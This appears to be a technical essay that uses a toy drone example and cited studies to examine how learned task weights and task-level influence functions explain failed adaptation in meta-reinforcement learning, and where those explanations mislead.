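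| 1/7, 1/7, 5/7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows are all perfect solutions, but they give different rankings. The goal at 1 comes second in one row, the goal at 0 comes second in another, and the two tie in the third. Any value of ω₄ from 2/3 to 3/4 gives a perfect solution, with ω₀ = 3ω₄ − 2 and ω₁ = 3 − 4ω₄.

Adaptation doesn't settle the matter. One gradient step moves the drone from θ to θ − 2α(θ − *g*), which leaves it at a distance of (1 − 2α)(θ − *g*) from the goal. The return after adaptation is therefore

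−(1 − 2α)²(θ − *g*)²

The factor (1 − 2α)² is the same for every goal, so the weighted mean is still the best starting point for the training tasks and 3 is still the best one for the failed task. The same sets of weights remain perfect. (If α is exactly 1/2, the drone reaches every goal in one step and all weights are equally good.)

The goal at 4 ranks first in every solution, so a list with one critical task would be safe here. This is partly luck, because adding a training goal at 5 would make the top-ranked task arbitrary too. Weights of 1/4 on the goal at 0 and 3/4 on the goal at 4 would still be perfect, but so would weights of 2/5 on the goal at 0 and 3/5 on the goal at 5.

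An algorithm will still return a single answer, which may depend on where the search starts. If the search starts from equal weights on the original three goals and takes small gradient steps that keep the total at 1, it ends at (1/13, 3/13, 9/13), where the goal at 1 ranks above the goal at 0. If it starts from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), it ends at about (0.16, 0.12, 0.72), where the goal at 0 ranks above the goal at 1.

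If two sets of weights produce the same model, the choice between them hardly matters when the aim is only to train a better model. In *DORM*, for example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use bilevel optimisation to learn weights for examples of human preferences, aiming for the best performance on validation data. They begin with unequal weights, based on the model's uncertainty and on disagreement between predictions. The choice does matter to an engineer who reads the weights as an explanation, because one set points to the goal at 1 and the other to the goal at 0.

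One remedy is to add a rule for choosing among perfect solutions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhu also co-wrote, addresses the same problem in language models. It explains a bad answer by finding training examples whose features, in a weighted average, match the answer's features. Several averages may match, so the paper calls the problem potentially ill-posed and looks for the set of examples with the smallest total distance from the answer. Its algorithm adds examples one at a time, nearest first, until some weighted average matches.

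With positions on the line as features, this procedure would select the goal at 4, then the goal at 1, and stop with weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3). The result is unique only because the rule favors nearby goals, so using the closeness of the selected goals as evidence that the weights are informative would be circular.

It is hard to say how common such ties are in practice. In the line example, three weights control a policy defined by one number, so different weights can give the same policy. A neural network usually has far more meta-parameters than there are training tasks, so different weights will tend to give different policies. But the outer problem depends only on the return on a few failed tasks, and many policies may do about equally well on those. Repeating the search from several sets of starting weights would show which of the top tasks stay at the top.

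### What a weight means

Each weight reflects how useful a task is in combination with the others. In the solution (0, 1/3, 2/3), the goal at 1 is useful because it offsets the goal at 4. Training on the goal at 1 alone would put the drone at 1 and give a return of −4 at the failed goal before adaptation, worse than the −1.78 from equal weights.

Turning the weights into a list of the top *N* tasks discards the proportions, so equally good weights can produce lists that are not equally good. If the engineers take the goals at 1 and 4 from the list and train on them equally, the drone starts at 2.5, and its return for the goal at 3 is −0.25 before adaptation. If they had the other perfect solution and trained equally on the goals at 0 and 4, the drone would start at 2 and that return would be −1.

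Near-duplicates can also push a useful task down the ranking. If the training set contained three copies of the goal at 4, they could share its weight of 2/3 and get 2/9 each, which is less than the 1/3 on the goal at 1. An engineer might conclude that the goal at 1 was the most important, although the three copies together have twice its weight. Adding up the weights of similar tasks before ranking them would avoid this. In *Coreset-based Task Selection For Sample-efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Toso and Anderson select a weighted subset of training tasks with different gradients, which should leave out near-copies, but they do so to save samples rather than to explain a failure.

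A task with a low weight can still matter, because some tasks pull harder on the meta-parameters than others. Suppose errors are penalized four times as heavily for the goal at 4, so its return is −4(θ − 4)². With a step size of 0.25, adaptation overshoots this goal and leaves the return unchanged, but it cuts the loss to a quarter for the other two goals. The goal at 4 therefore pulls 16 times as hard per unit of weight as each of the others. Equal weights put the drone at about 3.6, and moving it back to 3 requires a weight of only 0.11 to 0.16 on the goal at 4. That goal would never rank first, even though the drone could not reach 3 without it.

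### Helpful tasks and responsible tasks

The learned weights give a mix of training tasks that would have worked better, but they don't identify which tasks made the engineers' mix fail.

In the example with equal costs, the goal at 0 did the most to keep the drone away from 3. The meta-parameter would be 2.5 without that goal, compared with 2 without the goal at 1 and 0.5 without the goal at 4. Yet the weights (1/4, 0, 3/4) rank the goal at 0 second, so a list of two critical tasks would present the most harmful task as helpful. Influence functions, covered in the next section, estimate the effect of giving one task slightly more weight in the existing mix, and in this example they classify the goal at 0 as harmful.

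Extra weight on the goal at 0 hurts if nothing else changes, but some weight on it is useful once the goal at 4 has most of the remaining weight. An engineer who reads "critical" as "responsible for poor adaptation" might mistakenly remove the tasks on the list. Removing the goal at 4 would lower the pre-adaptation return at 3 from −1.78 to −6.25.

Liu, Xu and colleagues look for the training data responsible for a language model's bad answers. They observe that bad answers may result from missing or misleading information in the training data, and they study the misleading kind. A language model trained with human feedback learns to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly. If a bad answer gets a high score, the training examples that explain the score are at fault. The researchers reduce the effect of these examples by taking gradient steps in the opposite direction to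 the original training.

| | Bad answer from a language model | Poorly adapted task |
|---|---|---|
| What the method looks for | Examples that led to the bad answer | Tasks that would help the meta-policy adapt |
| What the repair does with them | Weakens their influence | Makes training attend to them more |

To address poor adaptation, Liu and Zhu use the second stage of their method to create variations of the critical tasks for further training, rather than simply keeping the meta-policy that the weights produce. That policy suits the failed tasks, possibly at the expense of others. With θ at 3, for instance, the return for the goal at 0 is −9 before adaptation, compared with −2.78 under equal weights.

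### When no mix would help

Ranking always produces a top *N*, whatever caused the failure. If the failed goal were at 6, the best possible mix would put all the weight on the goal at 4, because no weighted mean of 0, 1 and 4 can exceed 4. The drone would then start at 4, two units away from its goal. The list would correctly identify the most helpful training task but miss the actual problem, which is that the training set contains no goal beyond 4. It could also miss the cause if the trial flights never gather the informative data, or if the network is too small for the behaviour that the corner requires.

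A simple check is to look at the outer objective as well as the ranking. If the best weights substantially raise the return on the failed tasks, the mix of training tasks was part of the problem. If they hardly raise it, and the search worked properly, the engineers should look for another cause.

Combining different failures can also leave the search with no reason to single out any training task. Suppose the drone fails at both 3 and 1/3. Equal weights already put it halfway between them, at 5/3, which gives the best total return on the two goals, so no reweighting can raise the total. Each failure alone has an obvious remedy, which is to move the drone right for one and left for the other. Engineers whose drone fails in two opposite corners would therefore do better to explain each corner separately.

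### Are the critical tasks just the nearest ones?

According to the secondary summary, Liu and Zhu tested their method on drone navigation, stock trading, two simulated robots and the Meta-World benchmark. Their visualisations show that the critical tasks are those with goals closest to those of the poorly adapted tasks. The summary also reports that for the drone and the two simulated robots, the method worked best when about 10% of the training tasks were selected as critical, and for stock trading, about 30%. Larger selections included tasks that did not help the poorly adapted ones.

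These shares come from tuning *N* for performance, so they don't measure how many tasks are relevant to a failure. For the drone with 300 training goals, 10% would be 30 goals. If only six of them lay behind the pillar, the other 24 would be listed only because the list's length was set to 30.

The closeness of the selected goals is reassuring, because random selection would not produce it. But an engineer with a map could list the 30 nearest goals in seconds, so it is unclear why anyone should solve a bilevel problem to find them. The comparisons in the summary cover a task-weighting method, a fixed form of data augmentation and a form of regularisation, but not extra training on the nearest goals.

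On the line, the best weights do not always fall on the nearest goals. Suppose two training goals are at 0, one is at 4 and one is at 5, and the drone fails at 3. The two nearest goals are at 4 and 5, and training on them alone would put the drone at 4.5, for a return of −2.25 before adaptation. Equal weights on all four goals would put it at 2.25, for a return of −0.56, so the nearest-goals rule makes matters worse here. Putting three quarters of the weight on the goal at 4 and the rest on the goals at 0 would put the drone at 3, which is possible because these goals lie on opposite sides of the failed goal.

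This kind of balancing may matter less for a real policy, because it can learn different behaviour for different situations instead of a single compromise position. The reported closeness is what one would expect if a training task helps mainly by teaching behaviour that the failed task also needs.

Distance on a map can be a poor guide to that behaviour. A goal one metre from the corner but on the near side of the pillar may require a left turn, while a goal five metres away behind the pillar requires the right turn that the drone failed to make. The learned weights depend on how training on a task changes the return in the corner, so they could favour the more distant goal. It is unknown whether they do so in practice, because the weights in the published results tend to agree with distance.

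The method would be most useful where nobody knows how to measure distance between tasks, because learning the weights requires only returns. For example, it is unclear whether a drone with a heavier load is closer to one with a weak rotor or to one flying in wind, and stock trading tasks can't be placed on a map. But people also can't check the selected tasks by eye in these settings, so the evidence from nearby goals applies least there.

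## Measuring one training task's effect with influence functions

To measure how one training goal affected the drone, engineers could remove that goal, repeat the meta-training and fly to the corner again. Doing this for each of 300 goals takes 300 training runs, and variation between random seeds could easily outweigh the effect of a single goal. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished meta-policy, without retraining. It is the rate at which the loss on the failed task changes as one training task's weight increases slightly and the other weights stay fixed.

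Researchers had long used influence functions to measure the effect of single data points. In TLXML, Mitsuka and colleagues adapted them to whole training tasks. Their derivation follows the influence from the training task to the meta-parameters, then to the adapted parameters, then to the loss.

### From a training task to the failed task's loss

Write *ℓ*ₖ(θ) for the loss on training task *k* after adapting from θ. In reinforcement learning, this is minus the return after adaptation. With *n* training tasks, give task *i* a little extra weight ε:

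θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/*n*) × [ Σₖ *ℓ*ₖ(θ) + ε*ℓ*ᵢ(θ) ]

Setting ε to 0 gives the original training, 1 counts task *i* twice, and −1 removes it. As in the search for task weights, the gradients have to cancel at the minimum:

Σₖ ∇*ℓ*ₖ(θ(ε)) + ε∇*ℓ*ᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives the effect on the meta-parameters:

dθ/dε = −(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*ᵢ(θ)

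Here *H* is the average of the second-derivative matrices of the training losses. The gradient determines the direction in which training on task *i* moves θ, and *H* measures how steeply the average training loss rises as θ moves away from its trained value.

The new meta-parameters lead to new adapted parameters on the failed task *j*:

dθⱼ′/dε = (∂θⱼ′/∂θ) × dθ/dε

For MAML with one inner step, the matrix ∂θⱼ′/∂θ is I + α∇²*J*ⱼ(θ). The change in the adapted parameters then changes the loss on the failed task:

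d(loss on *j*)/dε = −∇*J*ⱼ(θⱼ′) · dθⱼ′/dε

A positive score means that more weight on task *i* would raise the loss, so the task is harmful. Mitsuka and colleagues define the score this way, but in their experiments they treat higher scores as more helpful, so they presumably reverse the sign before ranking. Anyone who repeats their work should check the sign first, since a mistake would reverse the ranking.

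The engineers need the training tasks only to compute each task's effect on the meta-parameters, dθ/dε. Once they have stored this derivative for each of the 300 goals, they can explain a new failure without the training data.

### What the scores predict for three goals

The drone on a line trained on goals at 0, 1 and 4, started at their mean, 5/3, and did badly on a goal at 3. In this example, *H* is the same number for every goal, and adding weight to goal *g* moves the starting point at a rate of (*g* − 5/3)/3. For the goal at 0, this rate is −0.56, so the starting point moves further from 3. The loss at 3 before adaptation is 1.78, and it changes at a rate of −2.67 per unit as the starting point moves right. The score for the goal at 0 is the product of these two rates, −0.56 and −2.67, which is +1.48.

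| Training goal | Score | Predicted loss without it | Loss after removing it and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.48 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | +0.59 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −2.07 | 3.85 | 6.25 |

With an inner step size of 0.25, all the scores and losses after adaptation are a quarter of these, so the ranking is the same.

Each prediction is 1.78 minus the goal's score, which treats removing the goal as a small change. The predictions are in the right order but badly underestimate the damage from removing the goal at 4. Part of the error arises because each goal is a third of the training set, so removing one also makes the starting point easier to shift. The formula ignores this and therefore underestimates each shift by a third. With 300 goals of this kind, it would underestimate each shift by only a third of one percent.

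The error returns when several tasks are removed at once. TLXML scores a group of tasks by summing its members' scores, which is useful when the training set contains many variations of one task. The goals at 0 and 1 have a combined score of +2.07, so the predicted loss without both is about −0.30, which is impossible for a squared distance. Retraining on the goal at 4 alone gives a loss of 1.00, compared with 0.25 when only the goal at 0 is removed. Removing the goal at 1 as well therefore increases the loss, even though its score is that of a harmful task.

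The scores also add up to zero, because the gradients of the training tasks cancel at the minimum. So unless every score is zero, some tasks will look harmful even when the mix of training tasks isn't causing the poor adaptation.

### The first step of the search for task weights

Influence scores and learned task weights are closely related. When all the task weights equal 1/*n*, adding ε/*n* to one of them is exactly the change in the derivation above. The score is therefore

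score of task *i* = −(1/*n*) × ∂*L*/∂ωᵢ

where *L* is the return on the failed task and ∂*L*/∂ωᵢ is the outer gradient of the weighting problem. The minus sign is there because the score measures loss. For the goal at 4, the outer gradient at equal weights is 6.22, and a third of that is 2.07.

Influence scores thus give the direction of the first step that Liu and Zhu's search would take from equal weights if it used the exact outer gradient. On the line, this direction stays the same for the whole search because only the distance to 3 changes, so the search that ended at weights of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13 changed each weight in proportion to its score. For a neural network, *H* and the gradients would change during the search, and the final weights could rank the tasks quite differently than the scores do.

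The goal at 1 shows the difference in meaning. Its score is harmful, yet the weights (0, 1/3, 2/3) solve the problem perfectly and keep its weight at the original 1/3. The score describes the effect of changing only this goal's weight, whereas the perfect solution moves the weight of the goal at 0 to the goal at 4. If the engineers overshot and trained with weights (0, 1/5, 4/5), the drone would start at 3.4. The goal at 1 would then have a helpful score and the goal at 4 a harmful one.

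An influence score is unique when *H* is invertible, so unlike learned weights, it can't depend on where a search starts. But the scores don't show how much to change the mix of training tasks.

### Large networks and flat directions

The formula requires the matrix *H*, which is unusually hard to compute in meta-learning. If the adapted model has *p* parameters and there are *q* meta-parameters, the chain rule requires the second derivatives of every adapted parameter with respect to every pair of meta-parameters, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to *pq*². In MAML, *p* and *q* are equal and these are third derivatives of the loss, so a network with 10,000 weights has a trillion of them for each training task.

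The Gauss-Newton approximation avoids them. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy (a loss that penalises low probabilities for the correct label), *H* has two parts. The first contains only products of first derivatives of the network's outputs. The second contains the outputs' second derivatives, multiplied by the differences between predicted probabilities and correct labels. If the model fits the data well, these differences should largely average out, so TLXML drops the second part. This reduces the computation to O(*pq*), or 100 million for the same network.

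In timing tests on small synthetic tasks, the exact calculation took 10,064 seconds for a network with 4,803 weights, while the approximation took 90 seconds. With 10,275 weights, the exact calculation ran out of memory. Where Mitsuka and colleagues could run both, the two sets of scores had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.81. This is close enough to identify broad groups of tasks, but tasks ranked next to each other could easily swap places. The approximation also relies on correct labels to justify dropping the second part. A drone has no such labels, so dropping that part when using returns would need a separate justification.

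Inverting *H* is also a problem. In a direction where *H* has eigenvalue λ, the training loss has curvature λ, and the formula divides the task's gradient by λ. A curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000, a negative curvature reverses its sign, and a curvature of zero makes the formula undefined. Large networks have many nearly flat directions because many settings of the meta-parameters fit the training tasks equally well.

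TLXML uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts *H* in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones. Where training ends along a flat direction depends on the starting weights and the learning algorithm, and Mitsuka and colleagues do not try to model this. Ignoring the flat directions could matter especially when adaptation fails. If the training goals rarely require flying behind pillars, the meta-parameters that control such flights may lie in directions the training loss barely constrains, and the pseudo-inverse would then remove the part of the explanation that the engineers most need.

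### Tests on image classification

Mitsuka and colleagues tested whether the scores identify training tasks that resemble the test task. All their tests used classifiers, mostly on problems with five classes and five labelled examples per class.

In the simplest test, each test task was an exact copy of a training task that the network had memorised, and this training task should have ranked first. The network had 1,285 weights and was trained by MAML on 128 tasks from MiniImagenet, a benchmark of photographs. Counting first place as rank 0, the identical task had an average rank of 12.6, with a standard deviation of 18.9. Of the 1,285 eigenvalues of *H*, 92 were negative, so training had not ended at a true minimum. With these set to zero and the pseudo-inverse used, the identical task ranked first every time. It still did when only the 64 largest eigenvalues were kept, but its average rank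 worsened to 2.0 with 16 and 8.6 with eight.

The method did less well on Omniglot, a benchmark of handwritten characters. Before the correction, the identical task had an average rank of 66.0, about what chance would give among 128 tasks. Removing 428 negative eigenvalues improved it to 7.8, and the best cut-off gave 0.8, so the number of eigenvalues kept matters a lot. In their larger experiments, Mitsuka and colleagues tried several values and took the one with the best self-rank, the rank of the identical task. Recognising identical tasks can't also count as a test in those experiments, because the method was tuned to do it.

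A second experiment added tasks made of random data to the training set. Useful training tasks should, on average, score as more helpful than these noise tasks. For a tiny network with 63 weights, they did so for 113 of 128 test tasks, and for 124 with the Gauss-Newton version. With larger networks and 8,192 training tasks, of which 1,024 were noise, the useful tasks scored higher on average for between 81 and 96 of the 128 test tasks, where chance would give 64. These experiments covered both image benchmarks and two learning methods, MAML and prototypical networks, which classify an image by its distance from the average of each class.

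Mitsuka and colleagues compare these counts with tossing a coin for each test task and find that they are very unlikely to be due to chance. But all the test tasks in a run share the same trained model, so their results aren't independent. For MAML on MiniImagenet, the standard deviation of the count across training runs was 11.1, about twice the 5.7 that coin tosses would produce. The average is still clearly above chance, but the evidence is weaker than the coin-toss comparison suggests.

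With few training tasks, noise tasks could score higher than useful ones. On MiniImagenet with MAML and 256 training tasks, the useful tasks scored higher for only 14 of 128 test tasks. Mitsuka and colleagues suggest that a few similar training tasks help an overfitted model and most ordinary ones harm it. If so, the scores may be accurate, and the expectation that useful tasks score higher may be wrong. The reversal did not occur on Omniglot with MAML, so the number of tasks can't be the whole explanation. Even so, for engineers with 300 training goals, a low score may not mean that a task is faulty.

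The third experiment used tasks with related meanings. Mitsuka and colleagues built a dataset called FC60, in which training and test images come from different classes but share 12 broader categories. For example, rays and flatfish appear in training tasks, while sharks and trout appear only in test tasks. Training tasks that share categories with the test task should score as more helpful than the rest. The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 1,024, where this happened. Task2Vec, an established measure of similarity between tasks, fine-tunes a separate network on each task and compares the results.

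| Categories shared, at least | TLXML with MAML | TLXML with prototypical networks | Task2Vec, 8 steps | Task2Vec, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 618 | 658 | 554 | 653 |
| 2 | 676 | 672 | 574 | 657 |
| 3 | 688 | 703 | 568 | 665 |
| 4 | 637 | 644 | 574 | 654 |

The value expected by chance is 512. At its best, TLXML matched Task2Vec, and it took 33 or 56 seconds compared with Task2Vec's 155. These times exclude the preparation that each method does once on the training tasks.

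However, Task2Vec also passes this test, and it only measures how similar tasks are. It never examines the meta-learned model, so it can't measure how a training task affected that model. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that TLXML measures influence. The experiment with identical tasks has the same weakness, since comparing the images directly would also find the copy. A decisive test would be to remove single tasks, retrain, and compare the change in loss with the score, as in the example with three goals, but none of these three experiments did this.

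### Comparing with retraining

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Evaluating Data Influence in Meta Learning*. They derived nearly the same task-level influence function and used it to edit a trained model as if randomly chosen tasks had never been in the training set. They then compared the edited model with one retrained from scratch without those tasks. Their baseline was a simpler formula that ignores how the adapted parameters depend on the meta-parameters. The table shows classification accuracy.

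| Dataset | Retrained | Edited with the full formula | Edited with the simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 79.1% | 78.0% | 54.2% |
| MNIST | 63.7% | 61.2% | 32.5% |
| MiniImagenet | 30.7% | 26.7% | 22.1% |

Editing took 46 to 75 seconds, compared with 244 to 683 for retraining. The simpler formula clearly damages the model, so the dependence through adaptation can't be ignored. It's less clear whether the full formula captures the effect of the removed tasks. Removing random tasks from a set of thousands may hardly change accuracy, in which case the unedited model, which the comparison leaves out, would also have come close to the retrained one. Similar average accuracy is also weak evidence about the effect of any one task.

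In another experiment, Ren and colleagues removed the tasks with the highest influence on MNIST and retrained. Accuracy fell from about 62% to 58%, a larger drop than when they removed tasks at random. This is better evidence that the scores identify useful tasks, at least as a group.

They also corrupted labels and used the scores to find the affected tasks. After they removed a quarter of the training data by score, accuracy was about 62.5%, compared with 55% for random removal. But either the description of the experiment or the reported detection rates must be wrong. They say they corrupted 80% of the tasks and found nearly all of them by checking 40% of the training data, but 40% of the tasks can contain at most half of the corrupted ones. They also report that randomly checking 95% of the data found only 45% of the corrupted tasks, when it should have found about 95%.

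To avoid the third derivatives, Ren and colleagues replace the costly part of *H* with a single number, based on the size of the gradients, that applies in every direction. Mitsuka and colleagues acknowledge that this works in practice for finding harmful tasks but say it lacks a theoretical justification. Their reservation is well founded. In Ren and colleagues' derivation, the validation loss depends on the meta-parameters only through the adapted ones, so the remaining terms of *H* are zero and the approximation has the same curvature in every direction. It therefore treats a direction that the training tasks strongly constrain as no harder to move in than one they barely constrain, and the ranking depends on the gradients alone.

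### When the policy collects its own data

Mitsuka and colleagues expect the extension to reinforcement learning to be straightforward, because their formulas need only gradients and hardly depend on the learning objective. This is reasonable in theory, since a policy's expected return already reflects which flights it would make. The derivation therefore holds if meta-training ends at the best θ for the expected returns.

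Real training uses a limited number of sampled flights and may stop well short of that point. Leaving out one goal early on changes the meta-policy, which changes the flights on all the other goals and therefore the next update. Estimating *H* would also be harder for the drone, because the second derivatives of the return after adaptation have to be estimated from noisy flights.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. It studies agents trained with PPO, which alternates between collecting experience and updating the policy. The data are fixed within a round, so the paper can score each record, or step of experience, with the gradient product described in *BXRL*. The score omits *H*, and its target is either the probability of a particular action or a stand-in for the return.

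PPO estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, many of the records with the most harmful scores had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, so training rewarded poor moves and discouraged good ones. This is more informative for an engineer than a ranking alone, because it points to the advantage estimates as the thing to fix.

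Removing harmful records before each update also helped. Across the test environments, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training, while removing records at random made learning worse. Removing every record with a harmful score was often worse than removing only some. Hu and colleagues think this is because the influence of several records isn't the sum of their separate influences. The same problem occurred when the drone lost both of its "harmful" goals.

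They concede that their scores leave out a record's effects on later data, so the scores don't clearly show how the agent would have differed without that record.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to include those effects. They define the influence of a record as the change in the target when they remove it from one update and replay the rest of training, including the collection of new data. To estimate this without replaying anything, they follow a small shift Δ in the policy's weights from one update to the next:

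Δ after an update = *A* × (Δ before the update) + *B* × (Δ at the start of the round)

The matrix *A* describes how the gradient step transforms the shift in the weights, and it depends on the curvature of the loss. The matrix *B* describes how the shift changes the weights further through the data, since a slightly different policy at the start of the round would have collected slightly different experience. In the round that contains the removed record, the data already exist, so *B* does not apply.

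Liu and colleagues found that some records in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, looked harmful within one round but improved the agent over several. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. Which records count as harmful can therefore depend on how many rounds the scores cover.

They then removed groups of records, retrained with fresh data, and compared the results with the predictions. The TLXML experiments lack this kind of test. On two simulated robots, the rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22 for their method, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simple gradient score. Their method did better, but a correlation of about 0.2 is low, and the test covered only two consecutive rounds.

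Even so, filtering records with these scores reduced the experience agents needed by an average of 42.8% in six environments. Filtering can succeed with inaccurate scores because errors partly cancel across many records, but this averaging doesn't help an engineer who reads only the top six of 300 training goals.

Leaving out *B* barely changed the correlations, which suggests that the effect through later data was small. Liu and colleagues also prove that this effect grows slowly with the number of rounds, relative to the effect through the gradient steps, if smoothness conditions hold and the learning rate shrinks. They caution that it may not be small in every setting. Meta-reinforcement learning is a plausible exception, because changing the meta-policy alters the trial flights, and those flights determine the adapted policy that makes the next flights.

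Other work attributes behaviour to whole trajectories, which are closer in size to a task. *TREX* (2026) describes a method that trains smaller policies without particular trajectories and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing ones. A reproducibility study, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), examines claims made by Deshmukh and colleagues in 2023, including that removing key trajectories lowers the estimated value of the starting state, and that a decision can depend on trajectories far from the state where the agent makes it. If the second claim also holds for meta-policies, the training goals that matter for the corner need not be near it. Retraining without a trajectory leaves the others unchanged when the recordings are fixed, but changes them when the agent collects its own data.

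None of these methods attributes a failed adaptation to a training task. A training goal supplies trial flights and post-adaptation flights throughout meta-training, so removing it changes training far more than removing one record. The larger effect should be easier to detect above the noise, but a formula based on small changes will predict it less accurately. For a small simulated problem, the engineers could measure the formula's error by removing a few of the highest- and lowest-scoring goals, one at a time, and retraining with several random seeds each time.

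## How reliable an explanation of failed adaptation is

Suppose influence scores pick out six of the 300 training goals, and the engineers conclude that the drone fails in the corner because of how those six shaped the meta-policy. The conclusion rests on five premises:

- The drone really does adapt badly to the corner, and the low return was not bad luck.
- The mix of training tasks is one of the causes.
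- The scores measure what the six goals contributed, rather than something that goes along with it, such as closeness to the corner.
- Another random seed, or another way of computing the scores, would pick out much the same goals.
- A score for a very small change in a goal's weight also predicts what happens when the engineers remove the goal or count it twice.

The last two matter most to engineers who intend to retrain, because retraining produces a new meta-policy from a noticeably different mix.

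### Bad luck and regression to the mean

The drone's return on a task depends partly on the trial flights it happens to adapt from. If the engineers test each of many goals once and list the worst, the list will include some goals that the drone handles badly and some where it was unlucky. The unlucky ones will usually look better on a second test even if nobody changes the drone, an effect known as regression to the mean.

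Suppose there are 100 test goals. On ten of them, the drone always gets a return of −60. On the other 90, it usually gets −20, but one time in ten the trial flights are unlucky and it gets −60. The engineers list every goal with a return of −60 and then retest those goals.

| | Goals on the list | Average return in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Goals the drone handles badly | 10 | −60 |
| Goals where it was unlucky | 9 | −24 |
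| Whole list | 19 | −43 |

Nearly half of the goals on the list are there by chance, and the average return rises by 17 points without any retraining. Keeping only the goals that fail both tests would leave the ten real failures and, on average, about one that failed by chance.

When returns are roughly normally distributed, the expected size of the effect is

expected next return = μ + ρ(*x* − μ),  with ρ = *V*(tasks) / (*V*(tasks) + *V*(luck))

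Here *x* is the measured return and μ is the average over all tasks. *V*(tasks) is the variance of the true returns between tasks, and *V*(luck) is the variance between repeated tests of the same task. If both variances are 100 and μ is −25, a task that scored −65 should score about −45 next time. If −65 was the average of four tests, *V*(luck) falls to 25 and the forecast is −57.

Repeated testing therefore solves most of this problem, and it takes little compute compared with meta-training. The engineers also need new flights to judge any later repair, because even a repair that does nothing would seem to work on goals that were chosen because of a single bad result.

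Unlucky trial flights can change the explanation as well as the return. An influence score is the product of two factors, and only one depends on the test. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) uses this split to show that, in a simple network, influence scores become more sensitive to small changes in a test image as the number of input dimensions grows. The split also makes the drone's explanation quick to check, because the engineers have already stored the other factor, a vector for each training goal. They can fly to the corner ten times with fresh trial flights, compute ten sets of scores, and see which goals rank near the top each time.

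### When exploration is at fault

Lin and colleagues showed that the choice of training tasks can cause failures. A ranking of tasks can't confirm that this choice caused the failure in the corner, because some tasks will rank first whatever went wrong.

The example of the drone on a line shows how misleading this can be. With training goals at 0, 1 and 4, the drone starts from 5/3, and normal adaptation leaves a loss of 0.44 on a goal at 3. If the trial flights for this goal provide no useful information, the drone has no gradient to follow and stays at 5/3. Positive scores still mark training goals as harmful, even though the drone failed to adapt because its trial flights were uninformative.

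| Trial flights | Loss on the goal at 3 | Score of goal 0 | Score of goal 1 | Score of goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.44 | +0.37 | +0.15 | −0.52 |
| Uninformative | 1.78 | +1.48 | +0.59 | −2.07 |

Informative flights would remove three quarters of the loss. Yet the ranking is the same in both rows, and the only sign of a problem is that every score in the second row is four times as large. Someone who saw only that row would attribute the loss to the goal at 0.

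They would be partly right. Removing the goal at 0 and retraining would cut the loss from 1.78 to 0.25, even with useless trial flights. Good trial flights would cut it to 0.44 without any retraining. These reductions, 1.53 and 1.33, add up to more than the whole loss, so it can't be split into a percentage for each cause. The premise is only that the mix is among the causes, which is true here. But it would be a mistake to stop looking for other causes after using the ranking to find one.

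To find out whether exploration is also a cause, the engineers could use a controller that knows the goal to make the trial flights, then adapt the same meta-policy to that data. If the return recovers, better exploration would have prevented the failure. With MAML, they would need to correct the gradient estimate, which assumes that the meta-policy made the flights. If the return doesn't recover, the result would be harder to interpret, because Stoican et al. found that adaptation can fail even with full information about the task. Their remedy is to teach the agent to collect small, informative datasets and to train it with a learned reward that encourages adaptation, neither of which a ranking of training tasks would have suggested.

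Sparse rewards, which an agent receives only at or near its goal, are an extreme case. *Enhanced Meta Reinforcement Learning using Demonstrations in Sparse Reward Environments* (2022) predicts that MAML will struggle there both to adapt to a task and to learn the meta-policy. If no flight gets near the corner goal, every flight has the same return, so the gradient on the failed task is zero and so are all 300 influence scores. A program that sorts the scores will still print a top six, and a little sampling noise will make those six scores differ. The engineers should therefore check the size of the scores before reading the ranking.

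### What the top six goals contributed

Influence scores seem most accurate at the top of the ranking, which is the part engineers read. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the scores of single training examples with the measured effects of removing each example and training further. In a small image classifier with 2,600 weights, the scores of the 100 highest-ranked images correlated well with the measured effects. The correlation was much weaker for images around the 30th percentile of the scores. Some of that drop is expected, because those images have similar scores and small errors can reorder them. Even at the top, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image being explained.

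These were effects of single images in supervised learning. With noisy flights, choosing the top six of 300 training goals adds another problem. Even if no goal affected the corner and the scores were pure noise from a normal distribution, the six highest would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean and could look influential. When some effects are real, the top six will usually be a mixture of influential goals and overestimated ones, and removing them will change the return less than their scores predict. This is regression to the mean again, this time in the training tasks' scores.

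Scores for single tasks can also miss an effect that several tasks produce together. Suppose the drone learns to pass the pillar on the right as long as at least three of the six goals behind it are in the training set. Its return in the corner is then −20, and otherwise −60. Removing any one of the six goals would have no effect, but removing all six would lower the return by 40 points. The engineers could detect this only by scoring or removing the goals as a group.

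The six goals may also rank highest merely because they resemble the corner, and the tests of TLXML don't rule this out. Similar tasks probably do often matter most, but the list remains a guess based on similarity until someone compares the effect of the six goals with that of the goals nearest the corner.

### New seeds, larger networks and other solvers

Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence scores depends heavily on the network. They tested the scores on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, by comparing them with the effects measured by retraining. The next table gives some of their rank correlations for the 40 highest-ranked training images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and retraining ranked the images in the same order. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

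| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with median loss | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 weights | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
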